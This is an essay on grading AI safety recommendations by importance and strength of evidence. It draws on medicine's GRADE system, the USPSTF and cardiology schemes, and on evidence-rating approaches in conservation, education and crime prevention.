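# Grading AI safety recommendations by importance and strength of evidence

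## What a graded recommendation is, and why AI safety advice rarely has grades

A graded recommendation is advice labelled with how much it matters and how well research supports it. Medicine has used such labels for decades, so a doctor reading a clinical guideline can often see how sure its writers are that a treatment helps. AI safety guidance mostly lacks them. Governments, standards bodies, research groups and companies publish long lists of practices for preventing severe harm from AI systems. Many of these lists appear in AI safety frameworks, which are documents that state how developers should manage that risk or how one developer will. Each recommendation is meant for a particular kind of actor and gives a practice to adopt, which may be technical (a filter on what a model will answer) or organisational (an outside audit).

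Outside testing is a typical example of a recommendation without a grade. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of practices for companies that build the most capable models, recommends model evaluations and adds that evaluation by independent third parties "can also help to verify claims" about a system's safety. A developer reading this learns that outside testing might be useful, but not how much harm it would avert or whether anyone has checked that it averts any. The developer also can't tell whether the same money would do more good if spent on another practice on the list, such as protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

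Suppose this developer can afford two of the four practices below, and all four cost the same. The grades are invented for the example.

| Practice | Importance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights against theft | High | High |
| Outside testing before release | High | Low |
| Watermarking AI-generated images | Low | High |
| A channel for outsiders to report flaws | Low | Low |

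Without the two right-hand columns, the developer will probably copy its rivals or pick whatever is easiest to explain to the board. The grades in those columns show that it should secure the weights first. The second choice is harder, and a single combined score would not be enough to make it, because it would rate both outside testing and watermarking "medium" although they call for quite different decisions. On these invented grades, watermarking works but prevents little harm. Outside testing might prevent a great deal, and a developer that pays for it should also pay to find out whether it does.

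Importance means how much harm a practice would prevent if it worked as claimed. Strength of evidence means how sure we can be that it does work as claimed. GRADE, the most widely used system in medicine for rating evidence and recommendations separately, calls this certainty of evidence.

The importance of a practice depends on how much it reduces a risk, as well as on how serious that risk is. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to judge 24 categories of AI risk. The experts thought that, if current trends continue, 18 of the 24 each have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or something comparable. The number fell to five if developers and governments took reasonable, cost-effective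 measures. That drop is an estimate of what many measures would do together, so it can't be used to judge how much any one of them would help.

A third term, strength of recommendation, describes how firmly a panel advises a practice after weighing importance, evidence, cost and side effects. A recommendation can be stronger or weaker than the evidence behind it. A panel might firmly recommend a confidential reporting line for staff on little evidence, because the line costs little and is unlikely to do harm. The same panel might hesitate to recommend a well-tested filter that also blocks a large share of legitimate medical questions. Readers who take "strongly recommended" to mean "strongly supported by research" will therefore sometimes be wrong, and the only way to prevent this is to print the grades separately.

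### Three kinds of study

How confident we can be in a practice depends a good deal on the kind of study behind it. In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets the treatment, then compare the groups. For example, a developer could switch on a new misuse filter for a random half of its accounts and count the harmful answers that get through in each half. Because the accounts were split at random, the two halves should be alike in everything else, apart from chance differences, so a large gap between them is probably due to the filter.

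In an observational study, researchers record what happens without assigning who does what. They might compare developers that hire outside testers with developers that do not. If the first group has fewer serious incidents, the testing may be the reason. But careful companies may both hire testers and take other precautions, any of which could explain the difference. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. They also have few companies to compare, since only a handful are at the frontier.

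A systematic review gathers the existing studies on a question using a method fixed and published in advance, so that reviewers cannot pick only the studies they like. The reviewers state their search terms and the rules for including a study, then judge the quality of the studies they find and combine the results. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a review of research on young people and AI, prints its full search string so that anyone can repeat the search. However, combining weak studies does not correct a flaw they all share, even if there are twenty observational studies.

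### The supply of advice

The database behind the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* holds 831 mitigations from 13 documents, which gives an idea of how much advice there is to grade. The initiative says it updates the database regularly. It uses "mitigation" to mean an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, which is roughly what "practice" means here.

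Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) built the database in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* using what they call a rapid evidence scan, which is looser than a systematic review. They started with widely discussed documents published between 2023 and 2025, followed up the references, searched for work by prominent authors and organisations, and screened the candidates informally. They then extracted each mitigation and recorded it with an identifier, a name and a description. They tried using language models to help, but the models sometimes invented, merged or skipped mitigations, so people did the extraction. They sorted the mitigations repeatedly until they had four broad categories and 23 subcategories, which covered 815 of the 831 items.

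The scheme has no field for whether a mitigation works, and the method could not have provided that information. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) points out that the categories come entirely from published literature, with no analysis of real incidents. The database therefore records what people advise. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which made the database, asks AI assistants in an instruction file to "clearly separate mitigation actions from evidence about their effectiveness". The initiative also promises on its web page to link each mitigation to supporting evidence. Those links would save a grading panel some work, but someone would still have to read the evidence and judge it.

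The number of documents that recommend a practice is a poor substitute for a grade. Two of the 13 documents, one from the US standards agency NIST and the other the UK list of 2023, supplied 373 of the 831 mitigations, or 45%. California's Senate Bill 1047, a proposed law on large AI models, supplied ten. Much of that gap must come from how finely each document divided its advice. Documents also borrow from one another, and if five of them took a practice from a sixth, all six mentions have the same source.

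The scan revealed two further obstacles to grading. First, Saeri and colleagues classified four of the 13 documents as making no link, explicit or implicit, between their mitigations and particular risks, so nobody can rate the importance of those mitigations without guessing which harms they address. Second, common terms cover different practices. "Red teaming", which broadly means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, can involve many methods and many imagined threats, and there is little agreement on who should do it. A study of one company's staff probing a chatbot for rude answers is weak evidence for hiring outside biologists to probe it for help with pathogens, even though both practices are called red teaming.

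### Partial labels already in use

Most lists don't rank their contents, and the more careful ones say so. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its processes were "not listed in order of importance", called the document a "potential menu", and warned that some of the measures might prove infeasible or undesirable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes prioritising controls in its definition of risk mitigation, but lists its table of example methods alphabetically and notes that not all of them will suit every developer. Alphabetical order avoids implying a ranking, but it leaves the prioritising to the reader.

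Of its nine processes, the UK list singles out six that many leading companies had committed to in July 2023 and offers two more as additional suggestions. This distinction reflects adoption, so although it looks like a grade, it doesn't show how well a practice works. Companies may commit to a practice because it works, or because it is cheap and good publicity.

Agreement among experts is another candidate for a grade. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, met in San Diego in 2025 to discuss how to test AI systems. UK AISI's summary, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, lists eight areas of consensus and five open questions. Members agreed, for instance, that evaluators should set their objectives in advance and report enough detail for others to repeat the work.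 They had not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how what it measures could lead to real harm, or which measures to prioritize when money and people are short.

This split is more informative than a flat list because it shows where the specialists still disagree. But specialists can agree on a recommendation without strong evidence for it. The case for clear objectives rests mostly on common sense, and it is hard to imagine a trial of it. Other consensus items can be tested, such as the advice to check transcripts of a model's answers for faults in the evaluation, but the summary doesn't show which of them have been.

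In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued *Best Practice*, its guidance on automated tests of language models. The section on choosing and designing an evaluation lists many things that evaluators "should" do, such as defining what they are measuring, inspecting test items by hand where possible, and considering whether a model has already seen the questions in training. None of these steps has an evidence grade. The guidance occasionally ranks its advice informally. It describes checking automated scores against human judgement as one of the most important changes in procedure when a machine does the grading, and it leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation that use less compute count as good practice. A third-party evaluator with a small budget would probably want similar comments on every step.

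In 2024 NIST's AI Safety Institute published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. In its comments on the draft, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body, asked the institute to give technical guidance where it could and to label practices "aspirational" where no such guidance existed. The request is partly reasonable, because telling a company to measure a risk that nobody knows how to measure is not much help. But the label would depend on whether instructions exist, which doesn't show whether a practice works or whether it is important enough to justify developing instructions for it. SIIA also warned about undue legal risk, and a label that turned a duty into an aspiration would help its members with that too.

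Two pieces of research come closer to grading evidence. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* marks each countermeasure as proposed, as designed or implemented, or as evaluated. These evidence labels are easy to assign, but they don't cover the quality or result of an evaluation. A countermeasure that failed a good test would get the same "evaluated" label as one that passed a bad test.

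The other is a survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), in which 76 experts rated how effective they thought each of 27 mitigations would be. Unlike the survey of 24 risks, it provides judgements about individual practices. But the ratings don't separate importance from strength of evidence, as grades should. An expert who rates outside audits as highly effective may mean that audits would prevent a lot of harm or that the case for them is solid, and readers can't tell which from the rating. The ratings also measure opinion, and a confident opinion may be based on many studies or on none.

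### Scores for companies

Published grades in AI safety go to companies rather than to recommendations. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, scores leading developers in its AI Safety Index, and Saeri and colleagues drew 87 of their mitigations from the 2024 edition. A company's score measures how closely it follows the practices the scorers think it should. Grading a recommendation means judging whether the practice deserves points in the first place. For example, a company could earn full marks for outside testing even if that testing did nothing to make it safer.

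### Why grades are rare

No published set of evidence grades for AI safety recommendations had been found by December 2026, although the literature is so scattered that one could easily have been missed. Grades are rare partly because the science is unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, which it attributes to the pace of technical change. It adds that new safety practices often fit badly with established risk management or may even undermine it. A study of a safeguard on one model may be a poor guide to how it works on the next. Nobody wants to wait for the worst harms to happen, so researchers also cannot simply compare how often they occur with and without a practice.

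A document's purpose also affects whether it includes grades. The UK government wanted to inform a discussion before a summit, and stated that it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies. Grades would have conflicted with that position. Authors who do want companies to adopt their advice have a different motive for leaving grades out, since a low grade gives a reluctant company an excuse not to adopt the practice.

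These explanations for the gap are reasonable, and the scientific ones are also the best argument against grading now. Grades might make guesses look more precise than they are, or entrench advice that should change within a year. This objection is much weaker if each grade has a date and the lowest level of the scale means "we do not know". A company told to "conduct outside testing" is already acting on somebody's guess about whether testing works, and it currently cannot tell how good that guess is.

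## How medicine grades evidence and recommendations

Early schemes graded medical evidence mainly by type of study. In 1979, a Canadian task force on routine health checks put randomised trials at the top of its scale, observational studies in the middle and the opinions of respected authorities at the bottom. Doctors could apply such a scale in seconds, but it tends to rank a small, sloppy trial above a careful observational study, and it doesn't account for whether a study measured anything that patients care about.

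Neglecting that last point has led to deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration licensed two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats associated with sudden death. A later randomised trial showed that the drugs made sudden death more likely. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues argued in *GRADE* (2008), a BMJ article explaining the system to doctors, that paying proper attention to the weakness of the evidence would have saved thousands of lives. They also describe hormone replacement therapy, which medical organisations recommended to women after menopause for a decade because observational studies, though inconsistent, suggested that it protected the heart. Trials later found no protection and possibly some harm. Ignoring good evidence does harm too. Expert advice on clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks lagged ten years behind the trials showing that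 they reduced deaths.

Doctors also had to make sense of many different scales, and the GRADE Working Group formed in 2000 to reduce the confusion. More than 120 organisations in over 20 countries endorse or use its system, according to the group's *What is GRADE?*. The group's official manual is now the GRADE Book. Cochrane (2025), a network that produces systematic reviews, says the book makes major changes to the method. A shorter version of the system, called Core GRADE, appeared in the BMJ in 2025 in seven articles led by Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's developers.

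### The question and the outcomes

A panel begins with a question that specifies a population, intervention, comparison and outcome (Guyatt 2025, *Core GRADE 1*). For example, it is better to ask whether adding steroids to usual care makes adults in hospital with pneumonia they caught outside the hospital less likely to die than to ask whether steroids help with pneumonia.

The panel also decides early on whether some patients need a separate recommendation, usually because they start from a different level of risk. A drug that halves the risk of death cuts it from 40% to 20% in very sick patients and from 2% to 1% in healthier ones, so a panel might recommend it only to the very sick. The relative effect itself differs between patients much less often. Answering users' questions on CLARITY Research's *Core GRADE* page, Guyatt advises dropping the idea that it differs unless there is a compelling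 biological reason to expect a larger effect in one group.

Next, the panel scores each outcome from 1 to 9 for its importance to patients. The highest-scoring outcomes are critical to the decision, those in the middle are important but not critical, and the lowest-scoring matter little. *GRADE: what is "quality of evidence" and why is it important to clinicians?* (2008) illustrates the scale with drugs that lower phosphate in people with kidney failure. Death ranks first and flatulence last, with heart attacks, fractures and pain in between. The phosphate level, which the drugs are designed to change, isn't on the list because it matters to patients only as a sign of something else.

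Reviewers then rate the evidence for each outcome separately. The same trials can provide strong evidence about deaths but much weaker evidence about quality of life, which is more subjective and harder to track over many years.

### Lowering and raising the rating

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating.

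The first is risk of bias, meaning faults in how researchers designed or ran their studies. For example, doctors may have known which patients were getting the drug, or many patients may have dropped out. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tells reviewers to label each study as low or high risk and then check which kind dominates the pooled result, an average in which more precise studies count for more. If high-risk studies carry most of the weight (the suggested cut-offs are 55% and 65%), reviewers normally lower the rating. Otherwise they compare the results of the two kinds. In one review of steroids for pneumonia, hospital stays were an average of 1.0 day shorter with the drugs in three low-risk trials (1,288 patients) and 4.4 days shorter in six high-risk trials (359 patients). The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the rating.

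Reviewers choose how many faults put a study at high risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues cite one review that required one fault, another that required two out of seven, and a third that required three out of eight. They think one or two is reasonable and doubt that anyone will ever settle the question.

Reviewers also lower the rating for inconsistency, when studies reach different results that nobody can explain. They lower it for indirectness when the patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the panel's question (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 5*). The evidence on encainide and flecainide was indirect because the studies measured the drugs' effects on heartbeats, but the question was about deaths.

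Imprecision is uncertainty due to chance. Researchers usually report an effect with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range where the true effect plausibly lies. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has reviewers compare this interval with a threshold, either no effect or the smallest effect that patients would consider important. If the interval crosses the threshold, the rating drops by one level. It usually drops by two if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. An interval that doesn't cross the threshold can still mislead when a few small trials report a huge effect, because later trials often fail to repeat such results. Reviewers therefore check whether all the trials together have at least as many patients as one properly planned trial would need.

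The last reason is publication bias. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency considered 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A reviewer who read only the journals would have thought the drugs worked far more reliably than they did. Since missing studies are hard to count, reviewers can lower the rating when they only suspect publication bias, for instance when all the studies are small and industry paid for most of them.

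Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence, normally only if they have found no reason to lower it. One reason to raise it is a large effect, which researchers often express as a relative risk (the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other). Under Core GRADE, a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can raise the rating by one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can raise it by two. Modelling studies suggest that hidden differences between groups rarely produce effects that big. For example, observational studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (confidence interval 2.98 to 6.68), which is enough to raise the rating from low to moderate.

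A second reason is a dose-response gradient, in which larger doses go with larger effects. Such a gradient can be misleading. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

The third reason applies when the likely biases would make the effect look smaller than it is. Suppose doctors give a new treatment mainly to their sickest patients, who still do better than everyone else. The true benefit is then probably larger than the measured one. Core GRADE omits this reason, though the Working Group still includes it in the minimum requirements for claiming to have used GRADE.

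The result is one of four levels. The middle column below paraphrases the 2008 definitions, and the right column gives the wording Core GRADE suggests for a treatment that appears to have an important benefit.

| Level | Meaning in 2008 | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | More research is very unlikely to change our confidence in the estimate | The treatment has an important benefit |
| Moderate | More research is likely to affect our confidence and may change the estimate | The treatment likely has an important benefit |
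| Low | More research is very likely to affect our confidence and likely to change the estimate | The treatment may have an important benefit |
| Very low | Any estimate is very uncertain | We are very uncertain whether the treatment has a benefit |

The Working Group now defines certainty as how sure reviewers are that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. This definition is easier to apply because reviewers don't have to predict what future studies will find. In the 2008 article, expert opinion has no level of its own because interpreting any study takes expert judgement. Experts' reports of their own clinical experience count as very low quality evidence.

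Guyatt treats this process as a way of organising judgement, though it looks like arithmetic. One reviewer wrote in about a single trial with only a handful of events that seemed to be rated too highly. Guyatt replied that a rating should match the considered view of the people making it, so if it looks too high to them, they have misunderstood how to apply GRADE. They could lower it by two levels for imprecision, or even three. This flexibility avoids silly results, but it also lets two careful teams reach different ratings from the same studies, so each team needs to publish its reasons.

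### A worked example: steroids for pneumonia

Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues take their main example from a review of randomised trials that compared steroids with no steroids in patients who caught pneumonia outside hospital. The outcome was death, which any panel would rate as critical.

When the reviewers pooled the trials, they found 29 fewer deaths for every 1,000 patients who got steroids, with a confidence interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Doctors would therefore have to treat about 34 patients to prevent one death, but the true number could plausibly be as low as 19 or as high as 167.

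Because these are randomised trials, the evidence starts with a high rating. If the reviewers find no serious bias, inconsistency, indirectness or missing studies, only imprecision could lower it. Suppose the panel decides that a treatment has to prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000 patients to be worthwhile. The best estimate of 29 is well above that, so the rating applies to the claim that steroids prevent an important number of deaths. But the interval reaches down to 6, below the threshold, so the rating drops one level to moderate. The panel can then report that steroids likely have an important benefit.

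With a threshold of 5 deaths prevented per 1,000, the whole interval would exceed the threshold and the evidence would stay at high. It would also stay at high if the panel asked only whether steroids prevent any deaths. The data are the same in each case, so a reader who sees "moderate" or "high" needs to know which claim the panel was rating.

In a second example, a review compared a reduced dose of steroids with the standard dose in patients with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The best estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 on the reduced dose, not far from the pneumonia result, but the interval ran from 60 fewer deaths to 36 more. If the threshold for an important effect is 10 deaths per 1,000, the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. That alone lowers the rating two levels, to low. The reviewers can say only that the reduced dose may prevent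 an important number of deaths.

Panels normally rate the evidence for a whole decision by taking the lowest rating among the critical outcomes. If the pneumonia panel also considered a serious side effect critical and had only low certainty about it, the overall rating would be low, even with moderate certainty about deaths.

### From evidence to a recommendation

The panel then decides whether to recommend the treatment, and how strongly. According to Andrews and colleagues (2013), the strength depends on how confident the panel is that the desirable consequences outweigh the undesirable ones. In GRADE, a recommendation for or against a treatment is either strong or conditional (also called weak). The GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook* also allows a panel to recommend a treatment only in research, or to make no recommendation.

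*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) separates main considerations from secondary ones. For an individual patient, the main ones are the balance of benefits, harms and burdens; the certainty of the evidence; and what patients value. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and fairness are secondary, though they count for more when a panel advises on a whole population. The Working Group expects panels to record a judgement on each criterion they use, along with the evidence behind it, so that someone who disagrees can see exactly where.

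Examples from the 2008 article show how each consideration can change the strength of a recommendation. Aspirin after a heart attack reduces deaths with little harm, inconvenience or cost, so a panel can recommend it strongly. Warfarin, a blood thinner, prevents a few strokes in low-risk patients with an irregular heartbeat, but it also causes bleeding and is inconvenient to take, so it gets a weak recommendation. Recommendations about chemotherapy depend on patients' values, because young patients with lymphoma almost always think a longer life is worth the side effects, while older patients may not. Cost also affected advice about preventing strokes. Aspirin was cheap enough to recommend strongly, but clopidogrel, then an expensive alternative, was not.

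In the pneumonia case, moderate certainty of an important reduction in deaths would be enough for a strong recommendation if the panel judged the side effects of steroids minor by comparison. If the side effects were serious, or if patients disagreed about whether the benefit justified them, the recommendation would be conditional. With low certainty, the panel would have to make it conditional except in a few special situations.

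Panels publish the strength of a recommendation separately from the rating of the evidence, because good evidence doesn't always justify a strong recommendation. For example, patients who have had a first blood clot in a deep vein with no obvious cause must decide, after some months of treatment, whether to stay on warfarin. High quality trials show that continuing prevents further clots but increases bleeding. Guyatt and colleagues say panels should make only a weak recommendation, because different patients will reasonably choose differently. If panels had to combine the two ratings, the quality of the trials would raise the grade, and a doctor might conclude that every patient ought to continue.

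A panel can also make a strong recommendation when the evidence is weak. Observational studies linked aspirin in children with chickenpox to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness. This evidence was low quality, but paracetamol relieves pain and fever about as well as aspirin. A panel could strongly recommend paracetamol because children would lose almost nothing by switching, even if the link later turned out to be false.

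### Complaints about complexity and trials

The most common complaint about GRADE is that it is too complicated, and its developers partly agree. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) attributes the problem to 20 years of separate papers, which left users with outdated, badly organised guidance. Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues (2025) announced that the GRADE Working Group would stop using one of its classifications, partly because it had confused users. Studies have also found that review teams often misunderstand and misuse ROBINS-I, a tool used alongside GRADE to judge bias in observational research.

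Core GRADE is the main response to this complaint. It reduces risk of bias to two categories and drops the finer thresholds for small, moderate and large effects. But there are now two versions of the method, which differ over the reasons for raising a rating. The Working Group discourages modified versions because GRADE was meant to replace a confusing mix of scales. A shorter manual also can't remove the need for judgement. In February 2026, *Challenges in using GRADE by systematic review authors* (Langendam, Neumann and Schünemann) was still responding to another team's account of the difficulties.

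The case for grading at all also rests partly on argument. Schünemann, Fretheim and Oxman (2006) reviewed the subject for the World Health Organization in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, and based their conclusions on the available evidence, what other organisations were doing and logic.

Critics also object that GRADE favours randomised trials, and its starting levels do. One answer is that observational evidence can be rated up, as it was for infant sleeping positions. Another is that some questions don't need a trial. Among more than 97,000 people in one database who had a colonoscopy as outpatients, 1.64 per 1,000 were admitted to hospital with bleeding within 30 days, and 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforated bowel. Both are very rare in any given month among people who haven't had the procedure, so Guyatt, Wang and colleagues consider the study as good as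 a rigorous trial on this point, even though it had no comparison group. Nobody has run a trial of adrenaline for anaphylactic shock or dialysis for terminal kidney failure either, because the benefit is obvious. *GRADE guidance 44* adds a procedure for combining trials with other studies, and notes that reviewers of public health measures or harms can seldom rely on trials alone.

These answers work for large effects and for harms that almost never occur on their own. They help less with a measure that cuts a harm by 30% and that nobody can test in a trial. A relative risk of 0.7 is too far from the 0.5 needed to raise the rating, so the evidence will usually stay at "low", however careful the studies. I expect many AI safety practices to end up in this position. "Low" still seems the right rating, because a difference between careful and careless organisations could easily produce a 30%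 gap by itself. But readers may take "low" to mean that the practice doesn't work.

### Letter grades for preventive care

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that advises on screening and other preventive care, gives each service a single letter grade. The grade combines how sure the panel is about the net benefit (benefits minus harms) with how large it thinks that benefit is. The USPSTF's *Estimating Certainty and Magnitude of Net Benefit* sets out the grid that turns these two judgments into a letter.

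| Certainty | Substantial benefit | Moderate benefit | Small benefit | No benefit or net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient |

A single letter is easy to act on. Doctors should offer services graded A or B and discourage those graded D. But three cells of the grid share the letter B, so a B could mean that the Task Force is very sure of a moderate benefit or only fairly sure of a substantial one, and the letter alone doesn't show which. More research might raise the grade to an A in the second case, but in the first case the grade is probably close to final.

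The bottom row, the "I statement", is the most useful part of the scheme for anyone grading a field with little research. The Task Force issues one when certainty is low because the evidence is missing, poor or conflicting, and it can't determine the balance of benefits and harms. A D grade requires at least moderate certainty that a service does no good or does net harm. The Task Force doesn't forbid services with an I statement, but the USPSTF's procedure manual advises that patients who are offered one should understand the uncertainty. Under GRADE, a panel with low certainty can still make a conditional recommendation, which is more helpful to someone who has to decide now.

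Grades can also differ between groups of people. For example, screening for bowel cancer gets an A for adults aged 50 to 75, a B for those aged 45 to 49 and a C for those over 75, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force*. A topic generally takes one to two years to go from selection to final recommendation, according to the same report.

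### Two labels in cardiology, and how often the top one appears

The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association issue joint guidelines that label each recommendation with a class and a level of evidence. The class shows how far benefit exceeds risk. Class 1 means doctors should do something, class 2a that it is reasonable, class 2b that it might be reasonable, and class 3 that it doesn't help or does harm. Level A evidence comes from several randomised trials or pooled analyses of them, level B from a single trial or non-randomised studies, and level C from expert opinion or very limited data. In 2015 the societies subdivided levels B and C, partly to separate randomised from non-randomised evidence and limited data from opinion alone.

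Like GRADE, this scheme lets readers see when a strong recommendation is based on weak evidence, as in "class 1, level C". But its levels of evidence depend more on study design than GRADE's do, so they resemble the older scales that GRADE was meant to improve on.

Level A evidence, the best kind, can be uncommon even for heart disease, which is among the best-studied subjects in medicine. *Scientific Evidence Underlying the ACC/AHA Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Tricoci et al., 2009) examined 16 guidelines then in force, which contained 2,711 recommendations. Only 12% of the recommendations (314) had level A evidence, and 46% (1,246) had level C. Even among the 1,305 recommendations in the top class, which give the firmest advice, only 19% (245) had level A evidence.

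Little had changed ten years later. Fanaroff and colleagues (2019) found that 8.5% of the 2,930 recommendations in 26 current American guidelines had level A evidence. In 25 guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology, which uses similar levels, the figure was 14.2%.

These audits don't show that the remaining advice is wrong. Some of it concerns things that nobody would test, such as taking a patient's history, and guidelines keep adding narrow questions that no trial has covered. A panel grading AI safety recommendations should expect to award few top grades, and would have reason to be suspicious if it awarded many. It also can't count on the share of top grades rising by itself. Fanaroff and colleagues compared current American guidelines with their earlier versions and found that the median share of recommendations with level A evidence had fallen from 11.7% to 9.0%.

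## How fields with few trials grade their advice

Cardiologists can consult large trials, but a wind farm operator who wants to keep bats away from the turbines has only a few studies. Countryside Jobs Service's *What works in conservation* (2022) describes four studies of ultrasound as a deterrent, three with mixed results and one with no significant effect. One study tested a textured coating for the turbines and found no effect. Conservation experts put both ideas in a category called "unknown effectiveness", so the operator can see that both have been tested without a clear answer yet.

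Several other fields with thin or awkward evidence have built their own grading schemes. These differ mainly in how they handle missing studies. Some withhold the grade, while others let experts draw on their experience or their knowledge of how a practice works.

### Conservation

The bat categories come from Conservation Evidence's *What Works in Conservation*, a book and online database about actions that protect wildlife and habitats. Conservation Evidence summarises the studies of each action and gives the summaries to a panel of independent experts. Each expert scores the action from 0% to 100% on effectiveness, on the certainty of the evidence and on harms to the species or habitat concerned. The experts must base their scores on the summaries alone, so an expert who has seen a method work in the field can't score it higher for that reason.

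The panel uses a modified Delphi process. Experts score anonymously, see a summary of the group's scores and comments, and can then change their own. After one or two rounds, Conservation Evidence takes the median (the middle score) on each scale and applies these cut-offs:

| Category | Effectiveness | Certainty | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | Over 60% | Over 60% | Under 20% |
| Likely to be beneficial | Over 60% | 40–60% | Under 20% |
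| Likely to be beneficial (second route) | 40–60% | 40% or more | Under 20% |
| Trade-off between benefits and harms | 40% or more | 40% or more | 20% or more |
| Unlikely to be beneficial | Under 40% | 40–60% | Under 20% |
| Likely to be ineffective or harmful | Under 40% | Over 60% | Any |
| Likely to be ineffective or harmful (second route) | Under 40% | 40% or more | 20% or more |
| Unknown effectiveness | Any | Under 40% | Any |

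Suppose five experts assess a fence that steers toads into a tunnel under a road. The scores are invented.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Expert E | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 70% | 85% | 50% | 70% | 65% | 70% |
| Certainty | 45% | 60% | 30% | 55% | 35% | 45% |
| Harms | 10% | 0% | 40% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

The fence is rated "likely to be beneficial". But if expert A had given 38% for certainty instead of 45%, the median would have been 38% and the fence would have been rated "unknown effectiveness". Any scheme with cut-offs has this problem, and the simplest remedy is to print the scores next to the category.

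The median also hides expert C's view that the fence does real harm. The median would still be 10% if C had scored the harm at 100%. Conservation Evidence partly deals with this by letting experts object to a category they think is wrong. Enough objections lead to a new round of scoring, though one expert's objection might not be enough.

The bottom row of the cut-offs separates a lack of evidence from a lack of benefit. An action with 20% for effectiveness and 70% for certainty is "likely to be ineffective or harmful", because the panel has good reason to think it fails. An action with 20% for both is "unknown". However, an action with 90% for effectiveness and 35% for certainty is also "unknown", and a manager choosing which of these two to fund would want to know which one scored higher for effectiveness.

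The certainty score covers only the benefits, so an action can be classed as a "trade-off" because of a harm that nobody has studied much. The panel also doesn't score harms to other species, and cost doesn't affect the categories.

### Education

Education researchers have run enough controlled studies that a grading scheme can count them. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity, rates over 40 approaches, such as homework and one-to-one tuition, on impact, strength of evidence and cost (*Teaching and Learning / Early Years Toolkit guide*, 2023). It counts a study only if the study took place in schools and compared pupils who got the approach with pupils who didn't.

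The impact rating measures extra progress in months. Researchers report results as effect sizes, a standard measure of the difference between two groups, and the foundation converts these into months. For example, an effect size between 0.45 and 0.52 becomes six months, the average impact of giving pupils better feedback.

Strength of evidence appears as padlocks. An approach with 120 or more qualifying studies starts with five padlocks, and the minimums for four, three, two and one are 80, 60, 40 and 11. It can then lose padlocks if:

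- few of the studies are recent
- many of them are not randomised trials
- many took place in conditions unlike normal school practice
- many had no independent evaluator
- the results vary a lot and nobody can explain why.

An approach cannot gain padlocks, whatever experts think of it. One with 85 studies, mostly by companies that sell it, would start with four padlocks and might end with three.

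An approach with fewer than 11 studies gets no padlocks, and the foundation doesn't publish a months figure for it. This stops a head teacher from spending the budget on an approach because of an impressive number from two small trials.

The separate ratings are useful to a school with limited money. One-to-one tuition, peer tutoring and secondary school homework each add about five months of progress on average. But tuition costs far more than peer tutoring, and the evidence on homework is very weak. The cost rating has five bands, from less than £80 per pupil per year to more than £1,200, and counts only what a school would have to spend beyond its existing resources.

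Counting studies is transparent, but fifty studies of a loosely defined approach may be less informative than five studies of a precise one. The Education Endowment Foundation warns that results for teaching assistants vary substantially between everyday classroom use and targeted help from trained assistants. France (2026), in *The Education Endowment Foundation Toolkit*, criticises how the charity combines existing reviews, using behavioural interventions as an example.

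### Crime prevention

An average effect is hard to use without some idea of what produced it. In *Introducing EMMIE*, Johnson, Tilley and Bowers (2015) complain that reviews of crime prevention usually report the size of an effect but often leave out other things practitioners need to know. Their EMMIE scheme rates systematic reviews on effect, mechanism (how a measure works), moderators (the conditions that change how well it works), implementation and economic cost. For each point, they separate what the evidence suggests from how thoroughly the reviewers covered it, and score the thoroughness from 0 to 4.

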